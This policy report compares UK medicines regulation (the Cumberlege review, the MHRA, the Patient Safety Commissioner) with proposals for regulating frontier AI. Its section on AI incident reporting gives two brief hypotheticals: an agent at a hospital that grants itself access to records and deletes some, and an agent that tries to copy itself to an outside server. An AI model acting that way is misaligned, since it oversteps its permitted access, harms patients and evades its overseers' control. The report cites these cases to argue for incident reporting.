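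Paying each of 100 technical staff an extra £100,000 would cost £10m a year before pensions and tax, or about 15% of AISI's £66m budget. Frontier developers could easily cover that through fees or a levy. It would be harder to get the Cabinet Office and the Treasury to let civil servants earn so much more than their colleagues, and often more than the ministers they serve.

Departures would also disrupt AISI more than they did the MHRA. The MHRA has many assessors who can review a generic medicine, whereas only a few people at AISI may know how to run a particular test for hacking or loss of control. Developers are the most obvious employers for those people, so AISI could lose them to the companies it was assessing.

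A simple example shows how a temporary loss becomes a lasting delay. Suppose an AI regulator receives 15 models a year and has just enough staff to assess them. It loses a fifth of its capacity for a year:

> 15 models received − 12 assessed = 3 models waiting

If the regulator then returns to full strength, it can again assess 15 models a year, but 15 new ones also arrive. The queue therefore stays at three, and each new model waits about ten weeks (3 ÷ 15 of a year) before testing starts. To clear the queue within a year, the regulator would have to assess 18 models, a fifth more than normal. It therefore needs spare capacity in ordinary years, which is hard to defend when a department is looking for savings.

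### When an AI assessment misses its deadline

If an AI law copied the medicines rule, a late assessment would delay the model's release. Developers and ministers would have a strong reason to keep the regulator properly funded, though they might find it easier to press officials for a quick approval.

Late approval could harm users of a frontier model more than users of a generic medicine. Patients can often take another version of the medicine, but if a British hospital or software firm cannot use a new model that its foreign competitors already have, the nearest substitute may be noticeably worse. Waiting would also protect Britain less than it seems to, because criminals abroad could use the model to attack British networks while the regulator was still testing it.

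The alternative is to let the developer release the model if the regulator runs out of time. The United States once had this rule for medicines. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, which later proved to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official reviewing it, thought the safety evidence inadequate. She kept the drug off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug needed the FDA's approval before it could be sold.

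Default release would be riskier still for frontier models. The most capable ones will probably take longest to test, so they would be the most likely to be released unassessed. A developer could improve its chances of default release by submitting a poor safety case or several models at once. Officials running out of time might refuse a model only to prevent its default release, which would be unfair to a developer that had cooperated.

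The rule would at least need to pause the deadline whenever the regulator lacked access or was waiting for answers. This September, a dispute between governments left AISI without access to new American models for 17 days. Under a 30-day deadline with no such pause, it would have lost more than half its testing time.

Default release makes more sense where the risk is low and the regulator can still intervene. The MHRA has planned a notification route for low-risk trials so that they can start sooner. An AI regulator could likewise allow small updates to hosted models after a few days unless it objected, and it could still order the developer to withdraw a faulty one. Open-weight releases should never qualify, since an order to withdraw them would come too late.

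A refund, like the partial rebates the MHRA has proposed, would not determine whether the developer can release the model, so the law would still need a rule for that.

For a new frontier model, the safer rule is to hold release until the regulator decides, with a way to limit the harm from a long delay. If the regulator missed its deadline but had found no serious danger, it could let a restricted group of customers use a hosted model while testing continued. An official would still have to approve this, and the regulator should have to publish how late it was and why. StreetGuide's *Parliamentary Written Question* records that the MHRA has published monthly figures on its trial decisions since March 2023. The agency was back within its legal limits six months after it began publishing them.

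## What the Cumberlege review found about the regulator

The Cumberlege review examined how the hormone pregnancy test Primodos, the epilepsy drug sodium valproate and the mesh implanted to support pelvic organs stayed in use for years after people had raised concerns about their safety. This was the opposite kind of failure from the delays of 2021 to 2024, which kept medicines from patients who could have used them. The events began in the 1950s and the MHRA has existed only since 2003, so some of the findings concern its predecessors.

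### How the review worked

Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, announced the review in February 2018 after long campaigns by patients. Julia Cumberlege, a Conservative peer and former health minister, chaired it and made its decisions with Cyril Chantler, a children's doctor, and Simon Whale, who also led its communications. They met more than 700 people around the UK, most of them women. They also took written evidence, questioned regulators, doctors and manufacturers at hearings, and used official archives in Britain and Germany.

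The Cumberlege review, formally the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety (IMMDS) Review, published *First Do No Harm* on 8 July 2020. The report made nine recommendations, all for England.

Hunt had asked how the healthcare system responded to reports of harm and how it could respond better. The panel could not award compensation or decide whether a product had caused a particular injury, and it had no legal power to compel witnesses. Bayer, which now owns the maker of Primodos, objected on legal grounds to the publication of some documents, so readers cannot check all the evidence behind the chapter on the drug. The panel acknowledged that few women whose mesh operations had gone well contacted it, so the testimony it heard is good evidence of how badly mesh could hurt people but cannot be used to estimate how often it did.

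### Primodos

From the 1950s to 1978, doctors gave women hormone tablets to test for pregnancy. A woman who was not pregnant would normally bleed within a few days. Primodos, made by the German company Schering, was the most widely used brand. Many mothers who took it believe it caused miscarriages, stillbirths or birth defects, including spina bifida, heart defects and missing limbs.

In 1967 Isabel Gal and colleagues compared 100 mothers of babies with defects of the brain or spine with 100 mothers of healthy babies. More of the mothers of affected babies had taken a hormone test, and the difference was hard to attribute to chance. The Committee on Safety of Drugs, an advisory body the government had set up after thalidomide, saw the results before publication. It consulted outside experts and found a substantial flaw in the comparison, because the mothers of affected babies came from all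 over the south of England while the mothers of healthy babies came from one hospital in Surrey. The committee decided against a general warning.

The review accepted that the evidence for a link was thin in 1967, but thought the committee should still have recommended that year that doctors stop using the tablets as pregnancy tests. GPs gained access to NHS laboratory tests for all women in 1967, so the tablets offered almost no benefit to set against even a small risk. Bill Inman, the committee's senior medical officer for adverse reactions, privately told Gal that the tablets had little value.

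The committee began its own study in 1969, and the early results were consistent with Gal's. By November 1974 the researchers had found that 23 of 136 affected babies (17%) had been exposed to a hormone test, compared with 9 of 149 healthy ones (6%). The Committee on Safety of Medicines, which had replaced the earlier committee and had legal powers, decided not to approach the manufacturers yet, partly because it feared a leak. It warned doctors in June 1975. "We are defenceless in the matter of the eight-year delay," Inman wrote in an internal memo. He later blamed the delay on more urgent work and a lack of staff and equipment.

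Officials also communicated badly. In 1970 a separate committee, which advised on NHS prescribing, persuaded Schering to remove pregnancy testing from the approved uses of Primodos. Nobody wrote to doctors about the change, and officials expected them to notice it in the package insert. The health department then licensed some rival products for pregnancy testing. Even after the 1975 warning, doctors wrote about 55,000 Primodos prescriptions in the year to June 1977, roughly 5,100 of them for pregnancy tests. The review found no sign that any regulator asked about this continuing use before October 1977.

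Whether Primodos harmed babies remains disputed. In 2017 an expert group set up by the CHM concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link, though the group could not rule one out. In 2018 Carl Heneghan and colleagues combined the existing studies and found a higher risk of birth defects. A second CHM group and the European Medicines Agency both judged that analysis unreliable. The review could not settle the matter, but its criticism of the 1967 decision does not depend on the answer, because a safe alternative was available.

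The review also examined how the MHRA had supported the 2017 group. The agency provided the secretariat, and some secretariat staff were present when the group made its decisions. The agency relied on members to declare their own interests. Marie Lyon, who chaired the families' association, attended as an observer and said the group's chair had rebuked her for trying to question a statement. The MHRA agreed to review its policies and apologised for the families' distress. The review team watched two later groups at work and saw no interference by staff. The team suggested an independent secretariat, but did not think the procedural faults had changed the 2017 conclusions.

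### Sodium valproate

Nobody disputes that valproate can harm an unborn child. About 10% of babies exposed to it in the womb have physical birth defects, and about 40% have developmental delay or autism. The review thought 20,000 was a reasonable estimate of the number of people affected in the UK. But some patients have epilepsy that no other drug controls, and seizures during pregnancy are dangerous too. So although the regulator could have ended the use of Primodos, it could not simply withdraw valproate. It had to make sure women knew the risk before they became pregnant.

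The health department already knew that valproate damaged animal foetuses when it first licensed the drug in 1972. It limited use to hospitals and specialist centres for a year and required them to monitor patients. In 1974 it lifted the limit, and the regulator arranged no follow-up of pregnancies. The MHRA could not find the assessment behind that decision when the review asked for it. In 1980 the Committee on Safety of Medicines discussed a study of birth defects and medicines taken in pregnancy. The department could not pay for it, and a subcommittee suggested giving the work to a student. In 1982 the manufacturer had details of 106 pregnancies, but the committee saw no need for formal action on the licences.

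Doctors received more information than patients did, and received it earlier. In 1973 the committee's advisers discussed a warning for another epilepsy drug and proposed leaving it off the package insert "so that there would be no danger of patients seeing it". The main valproate warnings followed a similar pattern:

| Year | Information for doctors | Information for patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Harmful to animal foetuses; for women of childbearing age, use only in severe or resistant cases | No leaflet |
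| 1983 | Safety bulletin describes birth defects reported with valproate | No leaflet |
| 1989–90 | Official datasheet adds the risk of spina bifida and similar defects | First leaflet, with advice to consult a doctor but no specific risks |
| 1994 | Advice on doses in pregnancy | A 1% chance of spina bifida |
| 2003 | Two to three times the usual rate of birth defects; possible developmental delay | Advice to discuss the risks with a doctor |
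| 2005 | Effects on verbal IQ | Some children may need extra help at school |
| 2010–11 | Reports of autism | Stronger warnings about pregnancy |

The 1994 leaflet did not give the rate of spina bifida in pregnancies without valproate, so a woman could not tell from it that the drug raised her risk. French doctors had a warning about autism in 2006, four years before British doctors did. The MHRA had no legal duty to add the same warning, because a European working party had left autism out of its agreed wording, but the review still considered this a missed opportunity. It also criticised the 18 months between the application to add the British warning and the MHRA's approval.

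In 2013 the MHRA asked the European Medicines Agency to reassess valproate, which led to new information materials in 2016. A survey that October found that only 20% of women taking the drug knew the risks. Since 2018 the rules have normally required women who could become pregnant to have counselling, effective contraception, a signed form and a yearly review with a specialist. Even so, 18% of women in a later survey by epilepsy charities did not know the risks.

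The MHRA told the review that it had issued repeated alerts and enlisted professional bodies and inspectors. It was frustrated by uneven progress. This is a reasonable defence of its recent work, because the agency does not employ GPs or run their surgeries. But it had long been clear that sending information was not enough. Studies in 1999 and 2000 found that only 27% of doctors read the regulator's safety bulletin. The review concluded that the whole healthcare system had acted too slowly, and it pressed NHS England to write to every woman at risk.

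### Pelvic mesh

Surgeons use pelvic mesh to treat stress urinary incontinence, in which coughing or exercise causes leaks, and prolapse, in which an organ drops out of place. A mesh tape for incontinence reached the UK in 1998, and within three years inserting it had become the most common operation for incontinence. Many women recovered well, but others told the review about severe chronic pain, repeated infections, damaged organs and the loss of their mobility or sex lives.

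Under European law, private certifiers, the forerunners of today's approved bodies, assessed higher-risk devices such as these. The MHRA did not approve the products and became involved mainly when something went wrong. In 2003 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments, recommended collecting results for at least ten years, preferably in a national register, but nobody set up a register.

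In 2011 the FDA announced that serious complications were not rare when surgeons inserted prolapse mesh through the vagina. The MHRA commissioned a study from York and published its own summary in 2014, judging incontinence mesh safe but advising caution with vaginally inserted prolapse mesh. A European scientific committee reached a similar view the next year, so the MHRA's position was consistent with expert opinion. NICE restricted vaginally inserted prolapse mesh to research in 2017.

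The women's accounts persuaded the review to recommend a pause in the use of mesh for incontinence in July 2018, before it had finished its work. The pause allowed narrow exceptions and was to last until surgeons met conditions on training and record-keeping. NHS England and the health department accepted immediately. Other bodies had already proposed all the conditions, but the system had never put them into practice. In its final report the review opposed a complete ban and wanted mesh to remain a last option for women who understood the risks.

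The MHRA's reassurance about incontinence mesh was based on incomplete data. Patient Safety Learning's critical commentary, *Regulatory flaws*, notes that hospitals readmitted more than 1,000 women with early complications from mesh slings in 2008 alone, while the MHRA's records for almost a decade showed 291 mesh complications. The comparison comes from the commentary, not the review, and the two figures count different things. But the gap is so wide that many complications almost certainly went unreported. In its evidence, the MHRA agreed that under-reporting was a problem but said it also used many other sources of data.

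An earlier Independent Review Group had told the MHRA to look for problems in larger datasets and learn more from users and patients, as well as investigating individual incidents with devices.

### The wider criticisms

Cumberlege's best-known criticism is that the healthcare system was "disjointed, siloed, unresponsive and defensive". Her covering letter applies those words to the NHS, private hospitals, regulators, professional bodies, manufacturers and policymakers together, so they cover the MHRA only as one of the regulators. The panel asked the public bodies how the failures had happened and found that each had worked within its own remit and none had dealt with the whole problem.

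Some criticisms concerned the MHRA directly. The IMMDS Review found gross under-reporting through the Yellow Card scheme, which many clinicians did not use routinely. Women had also been unable to update their reports when their symptoms changed. The MHRA had added an app and was working on a way to update reports. It said that it had argued for public access to reports about devices across the EU, but that other member states had refused.

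The review also objected that medical devices went on sale after less rigorous checks than medicines. The MHRA kept a list of only the lowest-risk devices and might not learn that a riskier one was in use until it caused trouble. The review accepted that this followed from European law.

Most stories of dismissive treatment were about doctors, but patients had found regulators unresponsive too. The review wanted the MHRA to show how patients' views had influenced its decisions, and to explain risks in words patients could use. In its evidence, the MHRA conceded that points on an IQ scale did not convey what life was like for the mother of a child affected by valproate.

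The lack of records made all of this worse. The review could not establish how many women had received mesh, taken valproate while pregnant or used a hormone test, because nobody had collected the figures. Some women had not known that their surgeon had implanted mesh. The existing information was scattered among hospitals, private clinics and GPs, and the MHRA could not have assembled it alone.

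### Recommendation 6

Recommendation 6, the one about the MHRA, states that the agency "needs substantial revision", particularly in how it handles reports of harm and regulates devices. It also states that the agency should engage more with patients and their outcomes, raise awareness of its role in protecting the public, and give patients an integral part in its work.

Under the more specific proposals in the supporting text, manufacturers would have to apply to the MHRA before selling a device, and the agency would keep a register of approved devices and could remove dangerous ones. Approval would come in stages, with wider use as evidence accumulated. Hospitals and other healthcare organisations would have to report harm within set times, and the public could search the reports. The MHRA would face binding deadlines for safety decisions and would publish its reasons.

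The review recommended a separate Patient Safety Commissioner who would speak for patients and answer to Parliament rather than the government. It did not propose abolishing the MHRA, changing its legal status or ending its fees.

### Industry money and conflicts of interest

The review recorded that drug companies paid for most of the MHRA's work on medicines, while the health department paid for 95% of its work on devices. Twelve people in the devices division, about 11% of its staff, had previously worked in industry, and two of them were senior civil servants. The MHRA replied that it needed their expertise and had strict rules. Staff could not hold shares in the industries they regulated, and recruits from industry could not work on their former employer's products for at least two years.

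The review agreed that the expertise mattered, but concluded that the MHRA was open to "both perceived and actual influences from industry" even with the rules fully applied. It called for a change of culture so that patients and the public interest always came first. Its discussion of conflicts of interest gives no example of fees changing an MHRA decision.

Sling the Mesh, a campaign group for injured patients, was harsher. It told the review that the MHRA had been too close to industry, and that shared policy aims and exchanges of staff reinforced the relationship. The review published this evidence but did not adopt it as a finding. It also accepted that an industry levy could help pay for registers of patients' results, provided the companies paying had no say in how the registers operated.

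### Which failures came from agency status or fees

Agency status cannot explain what happened with Primodos. In 1967 Britain had no executive agencies and no licensing system for companies to pay into. Weak law was part of the problem then, because only the manufacturer could withdraw the product. But the Committee on Safety of Medicines had legal powers from 1971 and strong warning signs by 1974, and it still waited until 1975 to alert doctors.

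Warnings about valproate allow a rough comparison of two legal forms. An ordinary part of the health department regulated medicines until 1991, when an executive agency, the Medicines Control Agency, took over. Warnings were slow under both arrangements. The committee told doctors in its 1983 bulletin about birth defects reported with valproate, but the drug's official datasheet did not include the risk of spina bifida until 1990. The British warning about autism came almost two decades after the agency took over.

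The evidence on fees is weaker, but it does not suggest that they were the main cause. If they were, we would expect regulation to have been worse for medicines, where companies paid, than for devices, where taxpayers did. The review found serious failures in both, and called for device regulation to become more like medicines licensing. The comparison is imperfect because medicines and devices also came under different laws. Mesh manufacturers did, however, pay the private certifiers that assessed their products, and could choose among them. This creates a stronger conflict of interest than the MHRA's fees, because a drug company cannot take its application to a rival British regulator.

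A lack of public money contributed to the damage. Inman was short of staff, and in 1980 the department could not fund a study that might have revealed the harm from valproate earlier. An annual levy on drug companies could have paid for the study.

The law and missing data explain more of the regulator's failures over mesh than the MHRA's status as an executive agency does. An independent corporation would have had to follow the same European rules on devices and would have received the same incomplete reports. Being part of the health department should have helped, because the health secretary can order the NHS to collect data. Matt Hancock did so for mesh in November 2019 at the review's request, 16 years after NICE first recommended collecting the data. The review blamed the department as well as the regulators for failing to see and correct problems that crossed organisational boundaries.

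Officials' fear of alarming the public also contributed. Inman later wrote that a scare over hormone tests could have caused panic among women taking the contraceptive pill, which contains similar hormones. In 1973 his colleagues worried that a warning about epilepsy drugs would cause patients needless anxiety. Officials in any kind of organisation can convince themselves that withholding such information is better for the public.

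### The same weaknesses in AI regulation

An AI regulator could apply the wrong standard of proof even if Parliament gave it strong powers. Primodos and valproate call for different standards. Where a safer substitute exists, as it did for Primodos, a regulator can act on reasonable suspicion because people lose little. For example, if a new version of a hosted model seemed more likely to help hackers, the regulator could order the developer to restore the previous version while it investigated. A model that hospitals or software firms could not easily replace would be more like valproate. The regulator might have to leave it in use, but should promptly tell users about the danger and check that they understand.

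Voluntary reporting would probably miss many AI incidents, as it missed injuries from mesh. The victim of a cyber attack may not know that the attacker used AI, let alone which model. Developers can find out more easily because they can keep records of who used a hosted model and when. A law could require them to search those records after a serious incident and report what they found. Such records may not exist for open-weight models, so the regulator would have to rely on investigators and victims.

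Responsibility for AI is also divided. AISI might discover a dangerous ability, the National Cyber Security Centre might see criminals using it, and the health or energy regulators might know which services were exposed. Each could do its job properly and still leave the danger in place, as the health bodies did with valproate. An AI Act should therefore name the body that must follow up a serious warning and give it the power to require answers from the others.

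## What changed at the MHRA after the review

The government took just over a year to reply in full to the Cumberlege review. The UK government's *Government response to the report of the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices* (2021) accepted the recommendation to reform the MHRA but rejected both proposals for compensating patients:

| Recommendation | Response in July 2021 |
|---|---|
| 1. Apologise to the families | Accepted (ministers had apologised the day after the review reported) |
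| 2. Appoint a Patient Safety Commissioner | Accepted |
| 3. Create an agency to compensate people harmed by medicines and devices | Rejected |
| 4. Set up schemes to pay for the care of people harmed by the three products | Rejected |
| 5. Open specialist treatment centres | Accepted for mesh, but not for medicines taken in pregnancy |
| 6. Substantially revise the MHRA | Accepted |
| 7. Record every implanted device in a central database | Accepted |
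| 8. Publish doctors' interests and industry's payments to them | Accepted in principle |
| 9. Set up a task force to carry out the changes | Accepted in part (a patient group advised on the response, but there was no task force) |

The government promised the MHRA a chief safety officer, two patient representatives on each expert committee, a better system for reporting harm and a statutory committee on devices. It refused to give the MHRA's expert groups an independent secretariat, arguing that secretariat staff take no part in discussions or decisions.

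The government was late on several promises. Ministers had aimed to legislate for a new device regime by April 2022, but its first major part took effect only in June 2025. They also published their first progress report five months late, at 6pm the day before MPs were due to question them about it. At that hearing, recorded in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), the health minister Maria Caulfield rated progress as "amber", which the committee's chair, Steve Brine, thought generous. A month later the committee urged the government to carry out in full the recommendations on the MHRA and the device database, according to GS1 UK (2023), a barcode standards body.

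### The Patient Safety Commissioner

Parliament created the post of Patient Safety Commissioner for England in the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, and Henrietta Hughes, a GP, took it up in 2022. She can require organisations to give her information and to respond to her recommendations by a deadline, but she cannot take up individual cases or order anyone to act. Her office began with four staff, and Cumberlege told MPs in 2022 that its budget was too tight.

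The Patient Safety Commissioner's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026) gives examples of her influence on the MHRA. In March 2025 she recommended that the agency, the health department and the drug industry's trade body restart work on digital patient leaflets. The MHRA began a project in May and consulted more than 250 patients, professionals and others. By December it had agreed an action plan for the project's second phase, so patients had yet to see much benefit. After someone raised concerns that pharmacists were dispensing valproate without proper warnings, regulators acted quickly and pharmacists received a national alert. These are the commissioner's own accounts, but they describe specific changes that others can check.

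She has had less success with compensation. After rejecting the review's proposals, ministers asked her to work out how a scheme might operate, and in February 2024 she recommended payments for people harmed by valproate and mesh. In October 2025 she used her legal power to demand information for the first time, to find out what had happened to her proposals. The minister replied on time, but said the decision about money rested with the Treasury and Number 10. She wrote to the Prime Minister in March 2026, but he had not replied when she completed her annual report.

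### A legal duty to put health first

Ministers must put public health first whenever they make regulations on medicines or devices under the 2021 Act, including those that set the MHRA's fees. In each consultation, they must explain how they have considered this duty. The duty does not directly change how an MHRA assessor judges a particular medicine.

Its effect on patient safety is hard to judge, because nobody knows what rules ministers would have made without it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021* (2026), a five-year report to Parliament, concludes that the rules still protect people well. But only 43% of those who answered a survey question about the device rules thought the rules were at least somewhat effective at protecting public health. Only 71 people or organisations commented on those rules, so the survey is weak evidence too.

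Officials now want shorter consultations, or none, for minor changes. In one case, correcting the names of abolished health bodies in the medicines regulations took a year, and the required consultation drew fewer than five responses. An exemption for such corrections would be sensible, but Parliament would need to define "minor" narrowly, because ministers have to explain in the consultation how they considered safety.

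### Yellow Cards and patient involvement

The government promised that by March 2022 the MHRA would have a new system, SafetyConnect, to bring together reports about medicines, devices and blood products and spot dangers sooner. It also accepted that the public should be able to search the reports. The system still depended on people sending reports, and healthcare professionals had no legal duty to do so. Kath Sansom, who founded the campaign group Sling the Mesh, told MPs in 2022 that two-thirds of mesh complications had not been logged for this reason. Manufacturers did have to report, but she pointed out that a manufacturer may never hear about a patient who tells only her GP.

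Complaints about the Yellow Card scheme have continued. A Commons motion in Parallel Parliament's *Medicines and Healthcare Products Regulatory Agency* (2025) describes the scheme as failing, with no process for following up serious or fatal reactions. It also accuses the MHRA of responding late to reports of heart inflammation and blood clots after Covid-19 vaccination. The motion records its supporters' opinions, not the findings of an inquiry. In 2025–26, people who wrote to the commissioner also complained about the limits of Yellow Card reporting. Many had already tried the NHS and the regulators without success, so their accounts are good evidence of what happens when reporting fails, though they don't represent everyone who reports harm.

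Patients now have more ways to reach the MHRA's leaders. The agency's board has a committee on public engagement, and Hughes was on the agenda of its public meeting in January 2026, according to the MHRA's published papers (2026). But the review had called for the MHRA to show how patients' views affected its decisions, which a seat on a committee does not do.

The main disagreement about the MHRA's culture is over how to judge whether it has changed. The agency conceded in 2021 that it had to change, and can point to new posts, committees and consultations as evidence that it has. Lawrence Tallon, its chief executive, says patients help the agency understand the real-world effects of its decisions. Its critics judge it by what happens after a patient reports harm. The Patient Reference Group, which advised on the government's response, warned in 2021 that patients would lose faith unless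 officials truly listened and took their views into account. The commissioner's correspondence suggests that some patients have already lost faith. The MHRA could answer its critics better by publishing how many patient reports led to an investigation, a new warning or a withdrawal, and how long each took.

### Valproate since 2020

The valproate reforms have the best evidence of success. In January 2021 the CHM found that two other epilepsy drugs, lamotrigine and levetiracetam, were safer in pregnancy. June Raine, then the MHRA's chief executive, told MPs in December 2022 that use of these two drugs among women who could become pregnant had risen by about 30%. Pharmacists had sometimes supplied valproate in plain packaging without the printed warnings, but since October 2023 they have normally had to dispense it in the manufacturer's original pack.

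Under the MHRA's strictest rule on valproate, introduced in January 2024, doctors must not start anyone under 55 on the drug, male or female, unless two specialists independently agree that no other treatment is effective or tolerable, or that the reproductive risks do not apply. Women already taking it who could become pregnant also need a second specialist's agreement to continue. The rule covers men because valproate may affect their fertility. In September 2024 the MHRA advised men taking valproate to use contraception as a precaution, because of a possible risk to children they father. It later confirmed that men already taking the drug did not need review by two specialists.

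NHS England's half-yearly count of women prescribed valproate while pregnant fell from a peak of 67 to a low of two between April 2018 and September 2025. Much of the fall came before the 2024 rule. The count was down to 25 in mid-2021, according to UK Parliament's *IMMDS Review follow up one-off session*, and to 17 when Hughes took office the following year. Campaigners, the MHRA, NHS England and the commissioner all pressed for safer prescribing, so the fall can't be attributed to any single reform.

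The count also leaves out people who change drugs and start having seizures again. In 2021 an NHS working group was examining the dangers of stopping valproate, including sudden death from epilepsy. A full assessment of the 2024 rule would have to weigh those harms against the birth defects the rule prevented.

### Devices already in use

New medical device regulations took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must have a plan for monitoring each device throughout its life, look for trends in reported problems, and regularly review the safety evidence. They must report most serious incidents to the MHRA within 15 days, a death or unexpected serious deterioration within 10 days, and a serious public health threat within 2 days. Makers of higher-risk devices must also produce regular safety reports.

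The rules would have helped with mesh, because a manufacturer would have had to investigate a pattern of complaints as well as individual incidents. But they apply only to devices supplied from that date, so they do little for women who already had implants. They also leave Sansom's problem unsolved, since a company can analyse only the complaints that reach it. A register of implants would help fill that gap. Cyril Chantler, who worked on the review with Cumberlege, told MPs in 2022 that NHS England's device register had achieved only 15% compliance and was expected to reach 80% in three years.

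Eighteen months is too short to judge whether the rules have reduced injuries. An early rise in reports might mean only that manufacturers were obeying the rules. The review's larger proposal, that manufacturers should apply to the MHRA before selling a device, is not close to taking effect. Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026) describes changes to the government's Health Bill that would support developing such a licensing regime in the future.

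### The Dash review and the commissioner's move

In July 2025 Penny Dash completed a review of patient safety organisations for the health secretary. Her report, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025), counts about 40 bodies with a formal role in the quality of care and argues that patients do not know which one to approach. Dash found that Hughes's work had extended well beyond medicines and devices. Hughes's best-known work outside those areas is Martha's Rule, which lets patients and families ask for an urgent review when a hospital patient is getting worse.

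Dash recommended splitting the commissioner's role. The health department would take over the wider work on patients' experiences, and the MHRA would host the work on medicines and devices. Patients would know where to report a harmful product, and their evidence would more quickly reach the people able to act on it. Ministers accepted all nine recommendations. They had confirmed the commissioner's move in their health plan on 3 July, four days before the report appeared.

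One objection to the move is that the commissioner may need to criticise the MHRA. Patient Safety Learning's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025), the charity's reply to Dash, expressed reservations about the effect on her credibility and independence. Within days of the announcement, a parliamentary question asked how the move would affect her ability to argue for reform of the agency (Parallel Parliament's *Patient Safety Commissioner* (2025)). Cumberlege had similarly worried in 2022, when the health department was supporting the new office, that Hughes might become "a creature of the Department".

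The MHRA has handled the Patient Safety Commissioner's day-to-day finances since April 2026, while the health department still funds and sponsors her role. She keeps her statutory powers, sets her own priorities and answers to Parliament. The commissioner, Henrietta Hughes, supports the arrangement and has been reappointed for a second term.

Formally, then, the MHRA cannot stop her investigating it, but she may become reluctant to embarrass people she works with every day. Her annual report says hosting "directly supports the MHRA in delivering its objectives", which is an odd aim for someone who may have to challenge those objectives. She is also deputy chair of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up. That role gives patients a voice in new rules, but could make it harder for her to criticise those rules later. The demands for information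 described in her report went to ministers and Number 10, so they don't show how she would treat the MHRA.

Dash also proposed moving the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates serious failures in care, into the regulator of hospitals and care homes. The government dropped that plan in October 2026 (Patient Safety Learning, *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions*, 2026). The investigations body will keep its separate legal status, and the commissioner will stay at the MHRA.

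### Reporting AI incidents and near misses

The Cabinet Office says the government will develop any rules on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses together with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to follow them. The MHRA's experience suggests several choices the government should make.

Both developers and the organisations using their models should have to report incidents. If a hospital uses an AI agent to manage appointments, the agent might give itself access to other records and delete some of them. The hospital can see which patients missed treatment, but only the developer may be able to explain what the agent did. A duty on the developer alone would repeat the weakness in device reporting, because the developer might never learn that anything had gone wrong.

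Suspicion should be enough to trigger a report, as it is under the Yellow Card scheme. The first report would have to come much sooner than the 15 days allowed for most device incidents, because the government expects that an incident involving AI agents could spread faster than other emergencies. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill proposes an initial notice of serious cyber incidents within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. AI incidents could follow the same timetable, with a later report once the developer has found the cause.

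Near misses are harder to find out about because they leave no victim to complain. If an agent in a developer's offices tries to copy itself to an outside server and a firewall stops it, only the company may know. The law would need to define near misses narrowly, because a rule that counted every dangerous request a chatbot refused would produce more reports than the regulator could handle. The law would also need to protect employees who report what their managers have left out, and provide for inspectors who can check the company's records.

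A reporting duty limited to the essential services in that bill could cover the hospital but not the event in the developer's offices, so near misses during development probably need a separate provision.

### Who plays the part of the unheard patient?

Mesh patients knew, or could find out, what had injured them. Sansom searched online for the name of her implant, found another woman with the same symptoms and started a group with 20 members. Nearly eight years later it had 10,000. Victims of an AI-assisted cyber attack may not know that AI was involved, so they may have nothing to search for.

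Some victims would be easier to find, because a person who follows dangerous advice from a chatbot knows which product gave it, and their family may know too. But for loss of control, the most serious harm may not have happened yet. The people most likely to notice the danger first are researchers and developers' staff, who may risk their careers by speaking up. They would resemble the patients who raised early concerns about mesh, except that they might also have signed confidentiality agreements.

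An AI safety commissioner who relied on letters from the public would therefore miss much of the harm. The office would need to take confidential reports from employees, obtain incident records from developers and trace harms back to particular models. This work is closer to that of the health safety investigators than to Hughes's role as a listener and advocate. A single office could do both jobs for AI, which would avoid the crowding of safety bodies that Dash found in health.

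### Whether AI needs an outside commissioner from the start

AISI tests models by agreement and has no power to approve them, so a new commissioner would have few regulatory decisions to examine. For now, parliamentary committees can question ministers about AISI's work. The case for a commissioner would be much stronger if Parliament gave an AI agency the power to license models. The agency would then have a reason to defend its earlier approvals when warnings came in, and much of the evidence would be confidential.

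Parliament should create the commissioner in the same Act as that power. Valproate campaigners began pressing the MHRA in 2013, but patients had no commissioner until 2022. An AI agency could make many important decisions in nine years. A small office that used outside specialists for difficult investigations would have a modest cost.

The AI agency should not host the commissioner's office. A commissioner can have close access to an agency's data without sharing its finance system, and Parliament could set the office's budget directly, as it does for the National Audit Office. The commissioner would not need a veto over licences, which would make it unclear who was responsible for them. But the Act should allow the commissioner to demand documents from the agency and developers, publish findings without the agency's consent, and set deadlines for replies. Hughes's experience with compensation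 suggests that the commissioner should also be able to require a reasoned decision from whichever minister has the power to make it, including the Prime Minister.

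## Whether industry funding and growth targets weaken the MHRA's independence

Companies could sway the MHRA through the fees they pay it or through their ties with its staff and advisers, and ministers could sway it by pressing it to attract investment. To establish bias, researchers would have to show that the fees, ties or pressure changed the MHRA's decisions. The Cumberlege review called the agency open to industry influence but gave no example of fees changing a decision.

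### Income from applicants

The clearest evidence would come from comparing similar applications. Researchers could check whether the MHRA accepted weaker data from companies that paid it more, or whether it approved more medicines as it came to depend on fees. Nobody appears to have checked either.

The BMJ has published a cruder comparison between countries. Demasi (2022), in *From FDA to MHRA*, asked six regulators about their funding, their openness and how often they approve new medicines:

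| Regulator | Budget from industry | Decisions that were approvals | New drugs approved by faster routes, 2020 | Routinely gets data on individual patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 50.5% | 83% | 16% | No |
| United States | 65% | 69% or 29%, depending on the FDA division | 68% | Yes |
| Japan | 85% | Not disclosed | 26% | Yes |
| UK | 86% | 98.5% | 36% | No |
| European Union | 89% | 88% | 50% | No |
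| Australia | 96% | 94% | 20% | No |

Of the five regulators that disclosed an approval rate, the three most dependent on fees approved at least 88% of applications, and the other two approved a smaller share. That fits the theory that fees encourage approval, but five regulators are too few to test it. Approval rates also depend on which applications companies submit and how each regulator counts them. In Britain, a company that expects a refusal can withdraw its application first. If the BMJ's 98.5% approval rate for the MHRA leaves out withdrawals, it understates how often the MHRA turns medicines down.

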